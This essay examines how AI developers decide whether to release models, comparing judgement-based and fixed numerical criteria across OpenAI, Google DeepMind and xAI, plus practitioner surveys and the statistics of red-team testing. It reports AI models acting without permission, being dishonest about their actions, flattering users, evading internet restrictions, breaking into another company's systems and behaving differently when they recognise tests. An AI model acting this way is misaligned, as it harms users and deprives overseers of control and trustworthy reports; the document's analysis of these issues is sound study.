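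One episode also can't show how reliable the testers' impressions are. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The testers' warning about the April version would have been weak evidence of a problem if they had found every update slightly off, but strong evidence if they had complained only about that one. The company's account doesn't include their earlier verdicts, and people are more likely to remember the occasion when the testers were right.

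OpenAI changed its launch rules in response. It said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Where it could not measure these perfectly, it committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B test results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions.

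Under this commitment, a tester's unease can stop an update that passed its tests, but the new rules include no provision for a good impression to excuse a failed safety test. If the testers are wrong, the usual result is a delay. But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, or how strongly, so a similar disagreement could still end in a launch.

### How the Preparedness Framework divides the decision

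OpenAI acknowledged that its review of general behaviour was less formal than its review of the most severe risks. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated nine days before the GPT-4o update began to reach users, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It does not cover sycophancy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

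For the areas it covers, OpenAI's process begins with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an assessment by outside specialists, or *red-teaming*, in which experts try to make the model do something harmful. Its finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound the tests were.

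The indicative threshold therefore works as an alarm. If OpenAI had built Heron and set the threshold at 60% on the written test, the group could have cleared the model without further work after a score of 58%. With a score of 62%, the group would have had reason to look more closely, but it could still have decided that leaked answers explained the result. The framework doesn't give the thresholds' values, so readers can't use it to work out how often the group departs from them.

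OpenAI has practical reasons for dividing the work between automated tests and specialists. It releases models more often than it used to, and automated tests can keep up with that pace but laboratory studies can't. It also treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. A model that scores just below an alarm threshold might exceed it six months later with better tools. Specialists can allow for this possibility, which the score doesn't reflect.

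The framework treats safeguards in much the same way. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and how effective it should be, and the Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards together reduce the risk enough. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objects that the sections on safeguards contain almost nothing about the level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection has force, because a group that wanted to be 99% sure that the safeguards worked and one that accepted 70% could both claim to have followed the text.

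The group that makes these judgements has limited independence. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and also appoint its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The leaders can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. As checks on the leaders, the board can reverse their decisions, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation.

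The framework is stricter at Critical, its highest danger level. If a model reaches that level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI had also recently discovered that another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many research projects connected with Astra or cyberattacks had to wait until they could meet a tougher security standard.

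OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework in the same month. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became that dangerous, which makes the timing look less convenient. The rule was also unfinished. It required OpenAI to stop, but OpenAI still had to write the standard for starting again and would itself decide whether it had met that standard.

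### GPT-6.1 Astra and an unpublished bar

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for how it reported its work to them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of *alignment*, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

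These statements describe two kinds of misbehaviour as having become worse. They don't include a test score, maximum failure rate or test name, and Jain did not say whether OpenAI had set the bar before it saw the results. The words "didn't quite" suggest a narrow miss. Otherwise, outsiders know only that OpenAI considers its bar "extremely high", in Jain's phrase.

Jain compared the model with its predecessor, so the bar could have been either a fixed limit or a requirement to do no worse than the previous model. Suppose Heron exceeds its instructions in 6 out of 100 test tasks. If the fixed limit is 5, Heron fails. Under the relative rule, it fails if its predecessor exceeded its instructions in 4 tasks but passes if the predecessor did so in 8. A company that uses the relative rule never has to say how much misbehaviour is acceptable, because the standard depends on whatever it released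 last. OpenAI's disclosures don't show which kind of rule it used, or whether it used one at all.

Jain also said that a model that is very careful to stay within its instructions may become lazy and give up when a task gets difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A formula that combined the two qualities would have to specify how much more overstepping to accept for a given gain in persistence. Few people would be confident enough to set that number before seeing the model, which makes this a natural case for holistic judgement. But OpenAI could also have avoided the need for that number by setting a separate minimum for each quality, so that no amount of persistence could make up for too much overstepping.

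The decision is good evidence that a developer can hold back a new model without a published rule requiring it. It is weaker evidence that a developer would put judgement ahead of good scores, which OpenAI did not do with GPT-4o. This time the test results supported the researchers' view, since the concerns came out of internal testing and the alignment scores had fallen.

OpenAI also had less to lose by holding the model back than it might have. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the same underlying model in further training. The company was under heavy scrutiny after the break-in at Hugging Face, and only days earlier it had paused training on its most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent had got around its internet restrictions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the decision as normal business and said the model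 would not have been good for users. He may be right, but a launch with more money at stake and less public attention would be a harder test of whether OpenAI holds to the same bar.

### Stage reviews and safety cases

The next day OpenAI published guidelines for *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in the guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company doubted that it could yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity. The guidelines did not cover the decision to deploy a model.

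OpenAI did recommend preset limits in one case, saying that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set specific thresholds that would block further progress. Such limits would help keep every other test reliable, because a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. A good score on overstepping or honesty would then be very weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

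By November OpenAI had adopted safety cases, along with reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to public release. It relies on different protections at each stage. During research, the model runs in *sandboxes*, computing environments cut off from other systems. While OpenAI is still unsure of a model's alignment, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on limits built into the surrounding system.

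This arrangement answers one objection to fixed criteria, that a single pass mark can't suit every use. A model might be safe enough in a sealed environment but not on a customer's computer. OpenAI could set a separate mark for each stage, but the general test it describes is whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access.

Some of the new requirements are much more definite than this. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models with no live internet access. That condition contains no number, but an inspector could check it without deciding what "sufficient" means. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the sandboxes, reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. A successful escape would be a clear failure whatever anyone thought of the model's character. Such conditions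 are harder to write for honesty or good judgement, the qualities at issue with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Outsiders may learn more about that bar from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI has agreed to give the four organisations access to some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, including source code and test data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's task is to find gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. If it had done this in September, it might have been able to say whether the tests measured the right things, but it could have said whether GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of a fixed limit only if OpenAI had one.

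### Google DeepMind's "expected harm"

Google DeepMind has moved closer to describing risk in quantitative terms, but has not adopted a numerical threshold. To set its capability thresholds, its staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then define the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so. Its biological threshold of mid-2025 relied on the word "significantly". Under version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by METR, the test is instead whether help to actors with low to medium resources would result in additional "expected harm at severe scale", compared with a baseline without generative AI.

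Expected harm normally means the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Expected deaths would rise from 10 a year to 30. Whether the model had crossed the threshold would depend on whether "severe scale" refers to the attack's 10,000 deaths or to the increase of 20 expected deaths a year. The definition has no figure that would settle this, so people still have to decide, as they did with "significantly".

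### xAI's two numbers

xAI, which develops the Grok models, went further than its larger competitors and published numerical conditions for release. Its first draft framework, from February 2025, applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI (2025) promised an update within three months. The update is dated 20 August, six months later. In it, xAI (2025) set two criteria for deploying a model:

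- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The questions come from an internal test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- The model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

The first criterion measures a safeguard. A model capable of explaining how to make a pathogen could pass easily if it reliably refused to do so, so this is the same kind of test as Heron's hundred forbidden questions. The second criterion concerns a tendency to deceive. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) defines lying as knowingly making false statements meant to be taken as true, so a model that is mistaken does not count as dishonest.

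Neither criterion limits what a model can do. The August framework lists four tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, including questions about practical virology and 40 hacking challenges, but xAI set no maximum score for any of them. It judged the nuclear risk acceptable mainly because governments tightly control the necessary materials and information. For cyberattacks, it relied on outside assessors, who had found its models less capable than a human professional. xAI therefore left much of the decision to judgement, even though METR had singled out its framework for its emphasis on numbers.

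The numbers are easy to criticise as too lax. A model that lied in 49 out of 100 MASK cases would meet the standard for honesty. The limit on restricted questions looks stricter, but a user can ask more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one answer in 14 attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. In practice, attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. The model might always refuse 95% of the questions and always answer the rest. Repeating a refused question would then achieve nothing, but a user who asked one of the other 5% would get an answer on the first attempt.

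Another criticism is that xAI was measuring the wrong thing. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with" the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. xAI used the test on the grounds that a tendency to deceive may make a loss of control more likely. That connection is plausible but indirect, because a model could answer truthfully in a short test and still conceal sabotage during a long task. xAI also warned that models may behave differently if they recognise a test.

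Anthropic raised a related problem with refusal rates in a November 2026 paper, which Kumari describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model that refuses every question about suicide will score well on refusals but may fail a person who needs sympathy and directions to human help. A model may also refuse a harmful request at first, then comply after several follow-up questions. xAI's first criterion doesn't limit how many harmless questions a model may refuse, so a model that refused everything would pass.

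However, Anthropic's remedy still involves measurement. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing a model that responds inappropriately at any point in one. It also wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. A developer could turn both recommendations into release criteria at least as exact as xAI's and much harder to satisfy. This criticism is therefore an argument for better numbers, and it would persuade only some of the people who prefer judgement.

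xAI's figures did have one advantage over OpenAI's bar. Because xAI had published them, a critic could attack the honesty limit within about two weeks, and anyone could see what the argument was about. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed was strict or lax. The same openness gives a company a reason to avoid numbers, since a vague standard attracts less ridicule than a bad one.

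xAI (2025) kept both criteria in the framework it published in December to comply with a new California law. The company repeated its plan to add more thresholds but had not added any. The honesty threshold also depended on a test that xAI could change, because it had reserved the right to revise its list of tests. In April 2026 it assessed Grok 4.20 with a modified version of MASK, and changing the questions may make a limit of one half easier or harder to meet.

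The xAI framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither number. In it, xAI (2026) says that it reviews "risk tiers" for each kind of risk and adds appropriate safety margins, but does not say where the tiers or margins lie. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. This wording is very close to what OpenAI had used since April 2025.

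xAI did not make the process weaker in every respect. It still calls its evaluations a precondition for public release, and it says it will proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. The new framework also covers manipulation, which the earlier versions did not treat as a separate risk. The company kept a binding condition but replaced the published numbers with its own judgement of what is acceptable. It does not explain why. It may have concluded that the old tests were misleading, as its critics had said, or it may have wanted more freedom. It may also have been adapting to European rules, since it took some of its new terms from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

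## Interviews and surveys of people who work on AI safety and responsible AI

Company documents rarely show what individual employees wanted, but several groups of researchers have asked people who work on AI related questions. Most of these studies concern *responsible AI*, a field that tries to stop products such as chatbots, search engines and hiring tools from treating people unfairly or harming them in other ways. Like the staff who test models for dangerous abilities, people in this field face deadlines and commercial pressure, but they seldom have to rule out a catastrophe.

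### What practitioners wanted from a checklist

The study closest to the question is *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020). The researchers designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. After 14 exploratory interviews and a first draft, they held 27 workshops where participants marked the items that would be easy or hard for their teams and commented on storyboards of how a company might use the list. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the group probably contained more people who cared about fairness than a random sample would.

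Most participants liked the idea. Their companies had no regular process for catching unfair behaviour, so engineers found problems by chance. When time ran short, teams first dropped whatever the official process didn't require. One engineer said "I get paid to go fast", and explained that competitors released something every week. Anyone who wanted to slow a launch had to object personally, and some feared this would hurt their careers. One participant wanted a "big red button" that people could press without being labelled troublemakers.

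A written list of checks could make such an objection a routine step. One product manager had seen this happen with accessibility, the work of making software usable by disabled people. Teams at first refused to delay products over accessibility problems. Once the company had a list of checks, a request for a review carried weight even if only one person made it, and teams did delay products. By this one person's account, the list gave junior staff authority they had lacked.

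Several participants also worried that Goodhart's law would apply in their own workplaces. Some thought that a team would complete the list and conclude that its product was fair, as teams had once done with security checklists. Others feared, before they saw the draft, that it would contain numerical thresholds. One product manager warned that an item asking whether a team had "met this number of things" would be easy to game. Another participant said that companies reward product managers for appearing to have done the right thing.

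The researchers left thresholds out of their checklist, which tells teams to define fairness criteria and later assess the product against them. A team that follows it still sets criteria in advance, and may include a number, but the team chooses that number itself.

The product manager who warned about gaming also complained that fairness work didn't affect any of the "top-line metrics" by which the company judged its teams, so it was hard to justify spending time on it. Another product manager wanted a vice-president to see a quarterly list that rated each team green, yellow or red on fairness. Both favoured numbers that would help them argue with their superiors, though the first distrusted a target that a team could meet without improving anything.

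Participants named several conditions for a checklist to work:

- It should fit the moments when a team already pauses, and come with templates and worked examples.
- Team leads should be able to adapt it to their product.
- Senior leaders should make fairness a priority and include it in the measures by which they judge teams.

These are predictions, because nobody had yet used the checklist on a real product. Later work has supported the demand for adaptation, however. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, studies how practitioners customise such a checklist, because general-purpose resources may not be specific enough to use.

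### Metrics that practitioners lacked

An earlier study, *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), found more demand for measurement than resistance to it. The researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 companies, then surveyed 267 people across the industry. One interviewee said that engineers had a checklist for a model's accuracy but nothing similar for fairness. Another said that "it's really hard to fix things that you can't measure". In the survey, 23% of those asked said it was very or extremely accurate that their team had fairness metrics, and 20% said the same of automated fairness tests. The researchers put these questions to only about 70 people, so the percentages are rough.

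Without such tests, teams often learned about problems from their customers. Just over half of respondents said it was at least very accurate that their teams found serious fairness problems only after deployment. Interviewees also wanted figures to convince colleagues. A manager of a translation product said a hundred examples of a fault would make it much easier to get people in the company to accept the problem and solve it. Colleagues needed convincing, since 36% of respondents said their team did not prioritise fairness at all, and only 21% said it did so a lot or a great deal.

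The same interviewees explained why good metrics were scarce. Academic measures of fairness mostly suit decisions about who gets something, such as a job or a loan, and are less useful when a search engine or image captioner repeats a stereotype. Teams working on similar products had tried to agree on a common test but found that each product had its own complications. People who reject a metric for these reasons may still want a better one.

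Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had received press coverage for unfair behaviour, so their interviewees may have been unusually keen on fairness. Less committed engineers might have been happier without a metric, because there would be no standard for them to fail.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends measurable outcomes for another reason. It argues that without them, responsible AI can look like a huge problem that nobody can solve, and staff may burn out or stop caring. The paper is advice to a US government commission based on one workshop, not a study of what practitioners think.

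### Authority and the cost of objecting

A measurement helps only if someone can act on it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI projects in industry. The most common problems were a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs against performance, and misaligned incentives. Decision-makers tended to act only under outside pressure. The researchers presented early findings in a workshop at a machine learning conference, where participants recommended giving veto power to people at several levels of a company.

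Unlike a fixed rule, a veto makes one person's judgement binding, and another person with the same veto might use it differently. People who ask for a veto are unhappy with how little their judgement counts, but they may not object to decisions being made by judgement.

Specialists can even benefit from vague rules. Rakova and colleagues cite research on corporate privacy by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found that ambiguous outside requirements made companies rely on their own privacy professionals. This gave those professionals more autonomy and power, and the ambiguity encouraged companies to go beyond compliance. Safety staff might therefore have good reasons, as well as selfish ones, to prefer a loosely worded standard, but only if their company listens to their advice.

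In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what makes people feel free to object, which they call "license to critique". They recruited 12 people from three teams at two companies, plus four members of an activist group. Each team spent 90 minutes playing a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually and asked how the game compared with ethics discussions at work.

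Many of the employees described limits on what they could raise. One woman had heard that she was "too negative at work" and now disagreed only about the subjects she felt most strongly about. Another participant found it hard to criticise a new technology in a large online meeting while colleagues filled the screen with approving emojis. A third felt more comfortable in the game because nothing said there would affect the next month's pay. But the members of one team played with their manager present and said they didn't hold back.

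The most common limit was "scope", a shared sense of which problems a team could act on. Colleagues dismissed some concerns as rare cases that would never happen, or as not worth the time. Internal review tools contained narrow questions, such as whether a model used protected demographic information, and did not cover wider effects on society. One participant said that harms nobody can measure "end up not being as easy to solve for".

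Written criteria, including the fairness checklist, give people permission to raise the concerns they list but can make other concerns seem out of place. If Heron's rule names three tests of biological risk, an employee who worries that Heron manipulates its users may hear that this is outside the review. The study is too small to show how often this happens, and Widder and colleagues warn against applying its results directly to other settings.

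### What experts agreed to in 2023

Specialists in severe AI risks have also answered a survey, though it barely touched on fixed criteria. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts in April and May 2023 what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. The 51 who replied rated up to 50 statements on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Twenty-five respondents worked at such companies. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 were at Google DeepMind and one was at Anthropic.

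| What developers should do | Agreed | Agreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks extensively before deployment | 98% | 92% |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 98% | 86% |
| Commission outside audits before deployment | 98% | 84% |
| Pause development if a model shows "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" | 92% | 75% |
| Publish their views on risk, including how much they are willing to take | 86% | 49% |

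None of the statements addressed whether a release criterion should be numerical or whether a company should set it before testing. The statement about pausing comes closest to a binding rule, but it doesn't define "sufficiently dangerous". An expert who wanted Heron's 60% limit and one who would rather trust the five specialists could both strongly agree with every statement in the table. Schuett and colleagues suspect that such abstract wording increased agreement.

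Overall, company employees agreed with the statements more than academics or civil society did. They were less supportive of pausing, averaging 1.4 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They were also less supportive of notifying a government before deployment, averaging 0.5 compared with 1.5 for academics. Neither difference was statistically significant, and employees were the most willing to let researchers from rival companies examine a model before release, which would be a considerable constraint. These results therefore don't establish that employees like safety work but dislike constraints.

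The researchers also held a workshop with 21 of the experts. Participants mentioned a lack of suitable evaluation criteria as an obstacle to best practices, and they listed how to define thresholds and adjust them over time as an open question. They treated the absence of agreed thresholds as a problem to solve. Survey respondents suggested 50 further practices. One was for companies to set out "red lines" in advance, but none was a numerical pass mark for release. That is weak evidence of opposition, since people may favour an idea without thinking to write it in a comment box.

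### Resistance or lack of power

In responsible AI, the evidence points more to a lack of power than to a dislike of criteria. Most of the practitioners who helped design the fairness checklist wanted a formal process, and Holstein's interviewees wanted metrics they didn't have. These studies did find a narrower resistance, to numbers that a team can game and lists that managers can use to close a discussion.

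Practitioners mostly hope that a failed check will stop a launch without anyone risking their career, and fear that a passed check will silence a justified objection. A criterion could address both if it were necessary for release but not sufficient. Heron would then have to score below 60%, but a score of 58% would not stop anyone from raising the outside tester's trick. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI similarly promised to let qualitative concerns block a model with good results. A team could still game the test, but it would gain less by doing so. None of these studies tried such a rule, so we can only guess that practitioners would accept it.

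Support for preset limits in principle is also easy to confuse with support for a particular number. A biologist might want preset limits and still reject a limit of 60% on a test whose answers have leaked. A survey like the one in 2023 would count that biologist as a supporter, while an executive in a release meeting might see only resistance. One way to find out whether people object to the proposed criterion or to all fixed criteria is to ask what test and limit they would accept. Those who reject every candidate probably object to all fixed criteria.

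At the companies building the most powerful models, the division between staff and employer is less clear. OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite doubts raised by its expert testers, which fits the pattern of safety staff having little authority. But Karnofsky, who had helped invent responsible scaling policies, pushed from inside Anthropic to loosen its binding commitments. Some safety specialists at these companies also advise directly on releases, which few of the fairness practitioners seem to have done. A fixed rule would give power to employees who are otherwise ignored, but would reduce the discretion of those who already have a say in releases. If this affects their views, support for fixed rules should vary with a person's role at least as much as with their concern about safety.

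### Asking the people who decide

No published study appears to measure what release decision-makers at frontier developers think of fixed criteria. Such a study would have to report separate answers for the staff who run the tests, the advisers who interpret the results and the executives who approve the launch, because the disagreement between these groups matters most and pooling their answers would hide it.

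Researchers would also need to find out whether people object to a criterion's number, its timing or its binding force. They could give each participant several versions of Heron's file and vary one of these features at a time. Only a small group of people makes these decisions, but researchers could still learn something from them because each person would judge many cases.

Researchers would have difficulty getting access to staff. Many of Holstein's contacts declined interviews because they feared bad publicity or the loss of trade secrets, and several teams also declined to take part in Widder and colleagues' research. An employer could run the survey itself, but Anthropic's poll of 16 employees shows how a company's own wording and follow-up questions can bias the answers. An outside organisation that already has access to a developer's staff and records would be better placed to run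 it, provided the employer never saw individual replies.

Researchers would still need to check stated attitudes against behaviour, because supporting a limit in a questionnaire has no consequences for the respondent. OpenAI's records, for example, should show how often the Safety Advisory Group cleared a model that had crossed an indicative threshold. Researchers could also survey the same people twice, once before testing begins and again when a model has narrowly failed to meet its limit a few days before launch.

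## Arguments for judgement and for fixed rules

A specialist may resist a fixed criterion because it would reduce her influence and still be right that the criterion is bad, so her arguments need to be assessed separately from her motives.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose Heron's developers ask it 3,000 forbidden questions and it refuses every one. They want to know how often it might give a harmful answer once it is on sale. Let *p* be the chance that it fails on any one question, and assume that the questions are independent. The chance of getting through *n* questions without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely, so statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

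(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so after *n* independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound *p* on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This result is known as the *rule of three*.

The bound for Heron is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If people use Heron 100 million times a day, and those uses resemble the test, its developers have not ruled out 100,000 failures a day. Heron might fail far less often, or never, but the test can't show it. The developers would need 300 million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one a day.

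Surgeons have faced the same problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death has shown only that the death rate is probably below 5%.

AI developers' results can be harder to interpret, because readers don't always know how many trials there were. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer gives neither the number of trials nor its rounding convention. The seriousness of a failure matters too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) argues that a clean record limits the overall risk only if developers also have a model of how much harm failures cause.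 A single usable recipe for a pathogen could be catastrophic, while a hundred thousand rude jokes would be an embarrassment.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how easily an unsafe model could pass a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance to about 5% |
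|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Specialists are therefore right that a clean score on a test of this size is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. But they can't detect a one-in-a-million fault by reading a few hundred answers either. Their judgement is better than the test at assessing such faults only if they have other evidence, such as good reason to think the model lacks a skill the attack requires. For common faults, such as flattering users or exceeding instructions, a few thousand trials are often enough, so most of the statistical objection doesn't apply.

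Developers can also learn more from each trial. Kaur describes a skilled attack that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model but only 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attempt is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test prompts where the suspected harm rate is 1 in 1,000. A company could build a fixed rule on this, such as requiring that five separate attack teams fail. It would first need to measure how well the attack works by trying it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the results of this check.

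Heron's original rule also had a statistical gap. It allowed useful answers to fewer than 5 in 100 forbidden questions, and Heron passed with 3. If the questions were a random sample, however, 3 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.6%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%, the company could have allowed only one useful answer. A rule needs to specify whether its limit applies to the observed score or the true rate, and the company can easily decide this in advance.

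### False alarms

Running more tests creates the opposite problem, because each added test can wrongly flag a safe model. Suppose a company runs 20 independent tests, each of which flags a safe model 5% of the time. The chance that a safe model passes all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a single flag blocks a release, the company will hold back about 64% of its safe models, and its staff will reasonably want permission to ignore some flags.

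The company could instead make each test harder to trigger. If each one raised a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm across all 20 would fall to about 5%. It could get the same result by repeating any failed test with fresh questions and blocking the release only after a second failure, since 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. But either change would make the tests more likely to miss a real danger. For example, a test that catches a danger 80% of the time would catch it twice in a row only 64% of the time.

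Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer dangers, but they can decide this before testing begins. A panel that dismisses alarms one at a time faces the same trade-off without any agreement on how many alarms to expect, so it may dismiss a real one because the last three were false.

### Whether the test measures the danger

The calculations above assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test writers often break the first assumption by producing many variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one version of a question, it will probably refuse the others. Kaur shows a standard correction for this. When prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the test provides only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. A set of 520 prompts would then provide about as much information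 as 150 independent ones.

Real use may also differ from the test in ways that a larger sample can't fix. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is only limited evidence about catastrophic misuse, because the queries came from ordinary users, not attackers. More generally, if all of a model's failures involve a kind of request that the test rarely includes, the model can pass easily and still fail often in use.

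In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) applies this concern to red-teaming. She argues that red-teaming depends heavily on the testers' expertise and creativity. Real attackers may think of something the testers did not.

A test may measure the wrong ability. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe a test of whether a model can discover new security flaws. The model receives a program with a hidden flaw and must use it to obtain a secret piece of text. The model may remember the solution if it saw the program in training, or look the flaw up if it has internet access. The testers can cut off the internet, but this makes the test less realistic because real attackers have access to it.

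This is one of the best arguments for judgement, because specialists who know about such weaknesses can allow for them. But nearly every test has weaknesses, and people tend to look for them when they dislike the result. Heron's developers had good reason to discount its score of 62% on a written test whose answers had leaked, though they might not have checked for leaks if it had scored 58%.

A company can keep most of the benefit of expert criticism by deciding beforehand what would make a test invalid and what would replace it. Heron's rule could have required a check for leaked answers whatever the score and, if more than a tenth had leaked, a retest on new questions with the same 60% limit. This works for known weaknesses, but judgement is still better for those nobody anticipated.

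### The cost of declaring a danger

Penalties can affect how people interpret evidence, even if they are trying to be reasonable. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a probability *p* that Heron is dangerous. If she lets it through, her expected loss is *p* × *H*, where *H* is the loss if it is dangerous. If she declares that it has crossed a threshold, the company avoids that risk but loses *C* through stronger safeguards or a delay. Declaring a crossing is the better choice only when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

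Let *H* be 100. If a declaration carries a penalty of 5, the assessor should make one whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5%. If the company adopts a stricter policy with a penalty of 50, the threshold rises to 50%. An assessor who thinks there is a 30% chance of danger would make a declaration under the milder policy but not the stricter one. A severe penalty can therefore weaken the rule it is meant to enforce. Outsiders may also misread her silence as a finding that Heron is safe.

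The problem gets worse if the company bears only part of the harm. If it bears a tenth, and the assessor counts only the company's losses, *H* is 10 for her. Even the mild policy then moves the point to 50%.

Andreoni (1991) made a similar argument about courts in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*. If courts convict only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, a heavier penalty makes conviction less likely. GovAI identifies the same incentive in Anthropic's old thresholds, and that incentive would explain the pressure Karnofsky described.

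By contrast, the blog post *How to Be Reasonable* (2016) presents a simple model in which harsher punishment justifies convicting on weaker evidence. In this model, a juror weighs an average person's risk of being wrongly convicted against their risk of becoming a victim of crime. The two arguments are compatible because Andreoni's is about what courts do when they worry about convicting the innocent, while the blog post's is about what jurors should do if they count every harm and benefit.

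The same applies to AI safeguards, because a response with a higher cost may also prevent more harm. Suppose the response that costs 5 would prevent a tenth of the harm, while the one that costs 50 would prevent all of it. The mild response is then worthwhile when *p* × 10 is greater than 5, and the severe one when *p* × 100 is greater than 50, so both become worthwhile when *p* exceeds 50%. Raising the cost weakens reporting only if it adds too little protection, or if the people who report don't care about the protection. The model fits Karnofsky's account because he believed that a pause by Anthropic alone would bring the public little benefit.

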